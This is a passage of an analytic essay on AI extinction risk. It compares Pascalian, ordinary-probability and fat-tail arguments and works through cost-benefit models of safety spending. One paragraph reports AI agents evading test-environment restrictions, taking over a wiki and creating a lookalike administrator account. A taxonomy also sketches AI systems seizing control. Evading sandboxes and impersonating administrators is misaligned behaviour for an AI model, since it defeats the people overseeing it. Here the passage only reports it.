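These statements are about ordinary probabilities. They concern the deaths of people now alive, within years or decades, and none of the quoted passages mentions future generations. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also treated the number as ordinary, comparing it to the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. But Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, and a senior position at an AI company does not show that he can forecast extinction.

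### Cases without a probability

The Center for AI Safety's statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Critch and Tsimerman note that its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history.

Someone could sign that sentence because they think extinction has a 10% chance, or because they think a tiny chance is enough when the stakes are so high. The comparison with pandemics and war might also appeal to someone who reasons from fat tails, since both have them. The sentence's brevity helped people with different views agree on it, but it also keeps readers from telling which argument each signatory accepts.

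Critch and Tsimerman omit a probability for another reason. They want to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill:

- **Nobody.** Machines come to run the economy and find solar panels more profitable than farms, until most people starve.
- **States.** Countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and one border violation sets off the next.
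- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff.
- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity to end rehearses its attack in a simulated world.
- **AI systems.** AI systems take control, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then use people and other living things as raw material.

The list is exhaustive, because any mass killing must be intentional or unintentional, and any intention must belong to someone or something. But a complete set of categories is not evidence that any of them is likely. If the five pathways were independent, the total probability would be about 5% if each had a 1% chance, but only one in 200 million if each had a one-in-a-billion chance. The stories make a catastrophe easier to imagine, as intended, but readers must supply the probabilities themselves.

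The taxonomy helps show where the severity records for wars and epidemics could be useful. They are relevant to the states pathway and to the pathogen in the institutions pathway, but not to scenarios in which the economy stops providing people with food or AI systems decide to kill them.

### The missing fat-tail case

None of the cases in the table relies on a fat-tailed distribution. Perrier and Carpenter et al. apply the mathematics of extreme losses to AI, but they do not go on to argue that AI risks catastrophe. Taleb et al. wrote their precautionary principle with genetically modified crops in mind.

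The clearest description of a fat-tail argument for AI catastrophe comes from an opponent. The From the New World essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes people who doubt every particular story about AI killing everyone but still put the chance at a few percent. According to the essay, they assume that because extreme events have happened before, an unprecedented event orders of magnitude larger must have at least a 1% or 5% chance.

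If anyone does reason this way, the essay's objection is correct. Probabilities can still be arbitrarily small under a fat-tailed distribution. With an alpha of 1.5, an event 1,000 times the size of the largest on record is about 32,000 times less probable than one that matches the record.

The essay's own argument for very low probabilities is weaker. It observes that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. But these figures assume that the coins are independent. If there is a 1% chance that someone has supplied coins with two heads, the chance of 40 heads is at least 1%. A shared flaw in how companies train AI systems could have the same effect. Even if probabilities in large systems do tend towards 0 or 1, the essay would still need to show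 that the probability of AI catastrophe tends towards 0.

The essay's historical argument is better. Past industrial and scientific revolutions changed the world and then slowed down, and the essay predicts that AI will slow down before it reaches superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, whereas an internal OpenAI model has recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander's argument extrapolates a trend in ability, not a curve of losses. It makes superintelligence more plausible, but a case for catastrophe also needs reasons to expect such a system to do harm.

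One commenter on the essay belongs to the group it criticizes but reaches a low percentage by adding up small probabilities for several specific scenarios instead. These include a system that learns the wrong goal in training and a person who deliberately builds a destructive one. This is an ordinary-probability argument, but the commenter wonders whether each small number reflects real evidence or only a reluctance to write down zero.

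### Critics who see a wager

Writers still make the comparison with Pascal. In September 2026 the technology site Techdirt filed Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, under the heading "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept". The post describes incidents in which AI agents evaded the restrictions on their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. They also created an account that resembled the administrator's, with one letter of the username replaced by a Cyrillic one. These incidents are evidence about how AI systems behave, though people can disagree about how worrying they are, and the Pascalian argument doesn't need such evidence.

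From the New World makes a more serious comparison. It quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who describes himself as a firm atheist but not one so confident that he sees only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of changing his mind. The essay takes this as a sign of religious thinking. Nobody should move from "I can't be that certain" to "so the chance is at least 1%", because 10⁻²⁰ and 1% are 18 powers of ten apart. Someone who picks a round percentage this way and then relies on the size of the stakes is making a Pascalian argument, even though the percentage makes it look like an ordinary one.

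Other critics criticize the numbers without mentioning Pascal. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the economist Tim Harford suggests that people who find the question too complicated "make up a number and call it P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such forecasts and adds that the public takes a figure like Hubinger's as an expert estimate. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard and asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to human extinction.

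Gold's objection applies to all the percentages in the table, including Carlsmith's, which Carlsmith himself calls subjective and unstable. A guess of 10% may be badly wrong, but someone who sincerely believes it has an ordinary reason to act, so the objection does not show that the percentages conceal a Pascalian wager. Benthall's complaint is harder to answer for the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement than for Carlsmith, who specifies the kind of system, what it would do and by when.

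The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the premises instead. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and jokes that this is higher than the odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The joke depends on both probabilities being of ordinary size. In the letter that Alexander was answering, Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes all-powerful, because any system is good at some problems and not others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. If that is right, the chance of catastrophe is much lower, and the ordinary-probability argument weakens without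 any appeal to Pascal.

Some critics distrust the motives behind warnings about AI risk. LaBossiere suggests that established AI companies benefit from frightening governments into regulations that keep out new competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that academics share the concern. In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, over half of 1,580 researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly severe.

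### What AI safety workers say

Ozy Brennan, who writes Thing of Things, collected AI safety workers' estimates while preparing an article for the magazine Asterisk. The estimates ranged from 10% to 99%, consistent with the published cases, and nobody defended a one-in-a-sextillion chance. Gowers, who is new to the subject and uncertain about it, notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view.

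Brennan agrees with the critics that some people have made the Pascalian argument, and calls them "very silly". One of Brennan's objections to it is the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. Suppose ten projects would each save 100 lives, and estimates of their value follow a bell curve around that number with a standard deviation of 50 lives. The project with the highest estimate will appear, on average, to save about 177 lives. If the standard deviation is 500 lives, it will appear to save about 870. The overestimate is therefore larger when the estimates are more speculative, so a person can accept the rule of maximizing expected value and still distrust a calculation that combines a tiny probability with an enormous payoff.

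Brennan's report is informal and gives no sample size or list of questions. Brennan worries about groupthink, since a 50% estimate can seem moderate to someone surrounded by people who say 99%.

Some people wrongly think their own reasoning is Pascalian. The post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* mentions people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and conclude that working on it means falling for Pascal's wager. Both figures are at least 100 times the post's one-in-a-million threshold for Pascalian probabilities.

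We can test whether a recommendation depends on a stated probability by asking how far the probability could fall before the author changed the recommendation. Brennan's estimate of about 1% is far below the answers in the interviews, yet Brennan still wants strict regulation of AI. The number matters despite agreement across so wide a range. At 1%, the expected loss is 82 million of the people now alive, which is enough to support strict regulation if the rules would remove a reasonable share of the risk. At one in a sextillion, the expected loss is less than a hundred-billionth of one life. Anyone who recommended the same regulation at that probability would have to count future generations, and would be making the argument that Brennan rejects.

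## Cost-benefit models: what follows without future generations

Economists have applied to AI the methods governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. Their calculations use ordinary probabilities and can leave out future generations. The results depend heavily on how much spending would reduce the risk, and a Pascalian objection can still apply if that reduction is tiny.

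### The price of a 1% risk

The value of a statistical life is the money a society will spend to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about this size, which they infer mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this price to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per head. If spending could remove the whole risk, this would justify spending more than 5% of GDP a year for two decades.

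Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. But roughly 0.3% of people died despite the response, so that figure does not show how much the response reduced the risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what money for AI safety would buy.

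### Jones's model

To allow for spending that removes only part of the risk, Jones imagines a typical person who gives up a share s of income every year for T years. At the end of that period AI kills everyone with probability δ, which falls as spending rises:

δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × e^(−ks)], where k = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%.

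The best level of spending is the point where a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, that point satisfies:

e^(ks) = k × φ × δ₀ × v × (1 − s)²

The squared term means each further sacrifice hurts more than the one before. For a 40-year-old American, $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. That person has fewer years left to lose by the end of the decade, which together with discounting reduces v to about 122. The solution is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

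| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
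| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

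The best spending was zero in a third of the simulations. This happens when k × φ × δ₀ × v is below 1, because even the first dollar spent then brings less than a dollar of benefit. The product is 4.2 in the baseline, but it falls below 1 if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value. Because the stakes in this model are finite, spending is not worthwhile if the risk is too small or the remedy too ineffective.

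### Counting ten years of costs

The percentages in the table are too high, because the equation includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 per person at Jones's value of $10 million a life. The recommended programme therefore costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth.

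Dividing the right-hand side of the equation by T corrects this. The baseline product falls from 4.2 to 0.42, so the best level of spending is zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. With an initial risk of 5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year. If Jones's simulations counted every year's cost, spending would be worthwhile in fewer than a fifth of them.

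The correction doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, which doesn't depend on the equation. The claim that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year needs more support. Spending that much for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only 0.03 points, but if the initial risk were 5%, it would lower it by 0.17 points. Spending on this scale is therefore justified only if the risk is several percent or the measures work better than Jones assumes.

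Cheaper and more effective measures could easily exist. Jones's formula assumes the first dollars spent are only slightly more effective than later ones, but real programmes usually begin with the best opportunities. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a different economic model and also finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending. In some of the cases it models, people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

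In Jones's model, AI arrives anyway and people choose only how much to spend on safety, so they cannot choose to slow its development. Lashkari notes that many proposals for reducing the risk would also change the pace of AI development. Slowing down makes people wait longer for medicines and higher incomes, a loss that does not appear in any safety budget.

### What people pay to prevent extinction

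The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small, separate risks. Applying it to extinction assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that people's behaviour matches this valuation.

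Chevalier uses spending on asteroid defence as evidence. Suppose American asteroid defence cost $3 billion and lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. If the benefits only just justified the cost, Americans valued a life at a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

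People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of its deaths, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also suggests that countries leave the work to one another, because a nation that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. None of these explanations shows that $0.75 million is the right amount to spend to prevent a death. A government that spent ten times as much to prevent a road death would need a reason to treat asteroid deaths differently.

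### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, examine a particular set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculate as follows:

1. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together they give a 17% risk of catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
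2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.
3. The measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
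5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, for whom the benefit is $517 billion.

The prices and discount rate are deliberately unfavourable to the measures. The benefits are 20 times the costs with the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

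Step 3 has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. This explains what their estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. For Americans now alive, and at the unfavourable prices, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, so the two analyses differ more than twentyfold on how much risk reduction the money buys.

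Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics, where the evidence is better. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the pandemic measures cost, even if no engineered plague ever threatened billions of people. The calculation uses the observed frequency of such pandemics, about one per century, so it does not need an estimate for an unprecedented event.

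AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. At the same unfavourable prices, that amount would pay for itself for Americans now alive if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 50,000. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for spending 1% of GDP a year, although there is still no track record to show that the money would achieve it.

Neither analysis places a special value on the survival of civilization, unlike Weitzman's example in which people would give up 83% of their consumption.

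### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley's second claim is that governments cannot use the longtermist argument, which holds that extinction is an overwhelming moral loss because it prevents an enormous number of future lives. The argument supports more spending than today, but they think it goes too far because it also supports extreme sacrifices by people now alive in return for minute reductions in risk.

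At $7 million a life, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth about $57,000 if only the 8.2 billion people now alive count. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the value to $70 billion. A government that accepted the second figure would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for such reductions. Shulman and Thornley also imagine such a government paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and building underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

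Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could keep such a policy. They object to using the argument to guide governments, but they do not claim that future lives lack value. They also leave longtermism a limited role. If Americans cared enough about distant generations to pay $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

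Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. The best measures save enough present lives to justify their cost, and each one reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

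This is plausible for pandemics, where many partial defences exist. It would be wrong for AI if the only effective measure were very expensive, such as a pause lasting decades. The two policies might then require opposite actions, and the choice between them would depend on the value of future generations.

### High risk and low influence

In both analyses, spending is worthwhile only if it changes the outcome. If φ is zero in Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero even when the risk is 50%. In Thornley's story of God's coin toss, the victim objects that paying the stranger to fix the toss sounds like Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. People who defend work on AI safety by citing a high probability of catastrophe are making the same argument as the stranger.

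Their defence works only if the proposed action also has a reasonable chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is more plausible for a government than for one person. A government can pass laws, fund research and negotiate treaties, while most individuals can contribute only a little to these efforts.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios with Critch, founded an institute in 2026 to bring mathematicians into AI safety, and Gowers joined its advisory panel. Tsimerman expects that a treaty to slow AI development would matter far more than mathematical theory, but he wants help of every kind. In Gowers's example, mathematicians lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves more than eight million expected lives. The next table divides the reduction and the lives saved equally among different numbers of contributors.

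| Contributors | Each one's share of the reduction | Expected lives saved by each | Value of each one's share to that person's own safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 82 | 10 cents |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 | a tenth of a cent |

At $10 million a life, the whole reduction is worth $10,000 to each person on Earth. That comes to $3.3 trillion for the 330 million Americans, so a government has good reason to pay for it. But each of 1,000 mathematicians working on it gains only $10 worth of personal safety from years of work. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, since nearly everyone benefits from a safer world but hardly anyone gains personally by working for one.

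The mathematicians therefore need an altruistic reason, and saving 8,200 lives in expectation gives them one, since that is far more than most careers achieve. But if 100,000 contributors each followed a rule of ignoring probabilities below one in a million, none of them would take part, and together they would give up all eight million expected lives.

### Small shares and long shots

Yudkowsky applies his rejection of Pascalian reasoning to whole projects rather than to each person's contribution. If a large project has a serious chance of success, he does not consider funding it a Pascal's wager, even though each extra dollar raises that chance only slightly. It becomes one if the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses the size of the payoff to stop discussion.

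*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives examples of small probabilities that people take seriously. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for it repeatedly, though most will never need the training. In an election with N voters, each voter's chance of deciding the result is roughly between 1/N and 10/N, which is below one in a million when there are more than ten million voters. The post therefore proposes that a risk reduction should not count as Pascal's mugging if some reasonable way of dividing it up gives shares of at least one in a million.

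Small contributions are reasonable when together they have an ordinary chance of success, but adding contributions does not always raise that chance. A million well-trained pilots do prevent crashes. But if a million people gave the stranger their wallets, the chance that he could fix God's coin would not change, because he either has that power or does not.

Work on AI safety could resemble either case. If 1,000 researchers each solve a different part of a problem that people can probably solve, they resemble the pilots. If they all depend on one theory with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, they resemble the people in the alley, and recruiting more researchers would not help. Airlines can also learn from millions of flights whether training works. AI researchers can test whether a method makes present systems behave better, but they cannot measure how much it lowers the chance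 of extinction.

Cost-benefit analysis gives governments some protection against the second case. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 330 Americans in expectation, worth $3.3 billion at $10 million a life. If an American programme costs more than this and still passes a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans now alive, it must reduce the risk by more than one in a million. But this protection depends on an accurate estimate of the reduction, and an official who wants the programme can easily inflate the estimate.

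### When safety work increases the risk

Both cost-benefit analyses assume that spending never raises the risk. In Jones's formula, δ cannot rise with s. But an effort to prevent a catastrophe might also cause one, so the relevant quantity is the difference between the two probabilities. If a programme has a 0.3% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.2% chance of causing it, it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as in Gowers's example. If the chance of causing it is actually 0.4%, the programme causes a net total of over eight million expected deaths.

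Such mistakes are possible because people who work on AI safety disagree about which projects help. Responding to Jones's paper, a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observes that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. The commenter fears that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good.

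Competition can also undermine efforts to limit the risk. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted its own AI development at great cost, poorer countries that value the immediate income more might respond by taking greater risks. Companies face a similar temptation. As Jones tells Gilson, each can reason that the race will continue without it and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should stay in.

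The possibility of making the risk worse weakens the argument for action by an individual more than by a government. When a mathematician's contribution might raise or lower the risk by one in a million, even a slight bias in judging which is more likely can reverse the result, and one person has little chance of discovering the bias. A government can pay for several approaches, have critics examine each one, and begin with measures that are unlikely to backfire, such as research into how AI systems work. Even this research can backfire if the findings also help companies build more powerful systems.

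## Comparison with other technologies: which objections hit which argument

One way to test the three arguments is to apply them to risks that are better understood than those of AI, such as the risks of genetically modified crops, nuclear power, the Large Hadron Collider and malaria vaccines. An argument for restricting AI proves too much if it would also rule out malaria vaccines. Asteroids serve as a control because nobody builds them and no company profits from playing down the risk.

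### Five comparisons

The Pascalian argument would rule out all four technologies. Suppose there is a 1-in-100-billion chance that a malaria vaccine starts a chain of events ending in human extinction. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. But if there is the same chance that a child saved by the vaccine grows up to prevent a nuclear war that would have caused extinction, the expected gain is also 100,000 lives. Whether the argument rules out the vaccine or requires it therefore depends on which scenario someone considers.

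The ordinary-probability argument would not justify forbidding any of the four, because no established group of experts gives one of them even a 1% chance of ending humanity. It doesn't apply to asteroids either, since Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or one in ten million per century.

The fat-tail argument gives different results for different risks. For asteroids, it draws attention to impacts far larger than any in human records without exaggerating them. If a large impact killed everyone, a one-in-a-billion annual chance would mean 8.2 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, complete protection would be worth $82 million a year. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives raises that to $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual economic output.

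Losses from nuclear accidents may well have a fat tail, so regulators who judged reactors by a few quiet decades could underestimate the danger. But a meltdown harms a region, not the whole world, so the fat-tail argument supports strict safety rules rather than a ban. The argument hardly applies to the particle collider, because the feared accident would destroy the Earth and the only alternative is no harm, which leaves almost no range of severities. Vaccine trials measure side effects directly, and one patient's bad reaction does not cause another's.

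| Case | Fat-tail argument | Pascalian argument | Ordinary-probability argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | Disputed | Forbids or demands them | No case for a ban |
| Nuclear power | Supports strict safety rules | Forbids or demands it | No case for a ban |
| Large Hadron Collider | Does not apply | Forbids or demands it | No case for a ban |
| Asteroids | Supports modest spending | Supports almost unlimited spending | No case for drastic spending |
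| Malaria vaccines | No case for a ban | Forbids or demands them | No case for a ban |
| AI | Unproven, for lack of a record | Forbids or demands it | Supports effective restrictions, if the stated probabilities are right |

### Weitzman's filter

Weitzman is among the writers who take fat tails seriously but have proposed ways to stop the fat-tail argument from applying to everything. His dismal theorem derives an unlimited expected loss from uncertainty about how widely outcomes are spread. He lists seven other dangers that might be as bad as climate change at their worst, including biotechnology, asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems. He asks whether taking the theorem literally would "freeze all progress".

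His answer is to judge each case by how much people already know. In the theorem, the probability density of extreme outcomes falls like a power law with exponent n + k, where n is the number of past observations and k represents prior knowledge, such as a scientific principle that limits the damage. More of either makes the tail thinner. When k is 1, the chance of an outcome at least ten standard deviations below the centre is about 1 in 200 with two observations and about 1 in 1.3 million with ten.

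Asteroids have a high n because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. Weitzman puts the chance of more than 20°C of warming within two centuries at very roughly 1%. A once-in-100-million-years impact has a 1-in-500,000 chance of happening in the same period, which is 5,000 times smaller (he rounds the ratio up to ten thousand). He thinks modified crops have a high k because natural selection limits what an artificial gene can do in the wild. Climate change has a low n and a low k because nobody has ever injected so much greenhouse gas into the atmosphere so fast.

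Weitzman admits that this ranking may be "little more than raw intuition". The filter is also hardest to use on new technologies, where people need it most. Every new technology starts with an n close to zero, so the verdict depends on k, which nobody can measure. For AI, Pinker's argument that intelligence cannot keep growing until it becomes all-powerful is a claim to this kind of prior knowledge. People who accept it will think the tail is thin, but there is little other basis for thinking so.

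### Taleb's filter

The other filter comes from Taleb and colleagues' precautionary principle, which covers only harm that has a fat tail and can spread through an entire system. For fat-tailed harm that stays local, they still want stricter risk management.

Taleb and colleagues use this restriction to answer the objection that the principle would stop anyone from crossing the road. Road deaths have a thin tail across a population, and one pedestrian's mistake does not make others repeat it. Others have objected that, by the same reasoning, people should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues reply that even a real monster could harm only people at Loch Ness.

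Nassim Taleb and his co-authors leave nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis as long as its use stays small enough for accidents to remain local. They would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power on a very large scale. They exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it, and they exempt antibiotics if their use stays local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control and which nearly everyone eats.

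It is unclear which risks count as "systemic", and a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog complained that Taleb and colleagues never clearly define the word. A vaccination campaign can give one product to hundreds of millions of people, so an undiscovered defect would reach them all, much as a defect in corn would. If the difference is that genes reproduce and vaccines usually don't, then the number of people exposed doesn't determine whether a risk is systemic.

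AI software would probably count as systemic, since people can copy it in seconds and many services may depend on the same model. We don't know whether its harms have a fat tail. If AI passes both filters, that is partly because we know so little about it.

### Why the filters disagree about modified crops

Weitzman thinks genetically modified crops are far less worrying than climate change, while Taleb and colleagues think they are a clear case for the precautionary principle. Both base their view on natural selection.

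According to Weitzman, endless combinations of genes have arisen over millions of years, and only the fittest have survived. A plant altered to suit farmers is therefore unlikely to outcompete wild plants. Resistant "superweeds" have so far been a minor problem for farmers, and breeders can add genes that stop a modified plant from reproducing.

Taleb and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that selection makes organisms safe only when changes start small, because a harmful mutation in one field dies out in that field. But engineers can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, and farmers can plant the result across a continent before anyone discovers a flaw. They note that in 2014, almost 90% of US corn and 94% of US soybeans were genetically modified.

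The two sides are partly answering different questions. Weitzman addresses whether a modified plant could take over by itself, and natural selection is a good reason to doubt that it could. Natural selection is less reassuring about a plant that farmers sow everywhere on purpose. Even then, a harmful crop could end humanity only if it did irreversible damage almost everywhere before people noticed and stopped growing it. Taleb and colleagues describe possible harm to health and ecosystems without explaining how it would become that severe. Another of Gelman's readers asked what pesticide in food had to do with ruin.

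Taleb and colleagues say they don't need biologists to settle the matter, since people consult a probability theorist about roulette, not a carpenter. One of Gelman's readers replied that a carpenter can help determine whether the wheel is fair. The disagreement with Weitzman supports this reader, because both sides understand fat tails but disagree about how genes and farms behave. The filters help people ask better questions about a technology, but they can't replace knowledge of how it works.

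### The collider and flawed safety arguments

Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. A German chemist, Otto Rössler, went to court to stop the machine.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays had already hit the Earth and the stars with at least as much energy without destroying them. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded that microscopic black holes "present no conceivable danger". They expected such black holes to evaporate almost at once. In case they did not, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, studied stable ones. They found that any that could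 consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would also have destroyed some dense stars long before those stars reached their known ages.

Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues point out that any such figure holds only if the safety argument contains no mistake.

The main example is an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. One safety study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain an error. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider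 had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out.

Ord and colleagues ask how safe the Large Hadron Collider must be to keep the expected loss below 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the total risk of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think nobody could claim a figure that low without further argument.

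This last step is open to question, because many flawed arguments have true conclusions. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake about survival, their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Mistakes can hide real danger, as they did in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers overlooked a reaction, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. But they already knew that a bomb could do enormous damage. A gap in the collider's safety argument would not by itself mean that the collider had a way to destroy the Earth.

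Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works if the chances are exactly equal or if differences too small to estimate don't matter. Someone who strictly maximizes expected value cannot ignore such differences, as Balfour's story about Pascal and the two grocery shops illustrates.

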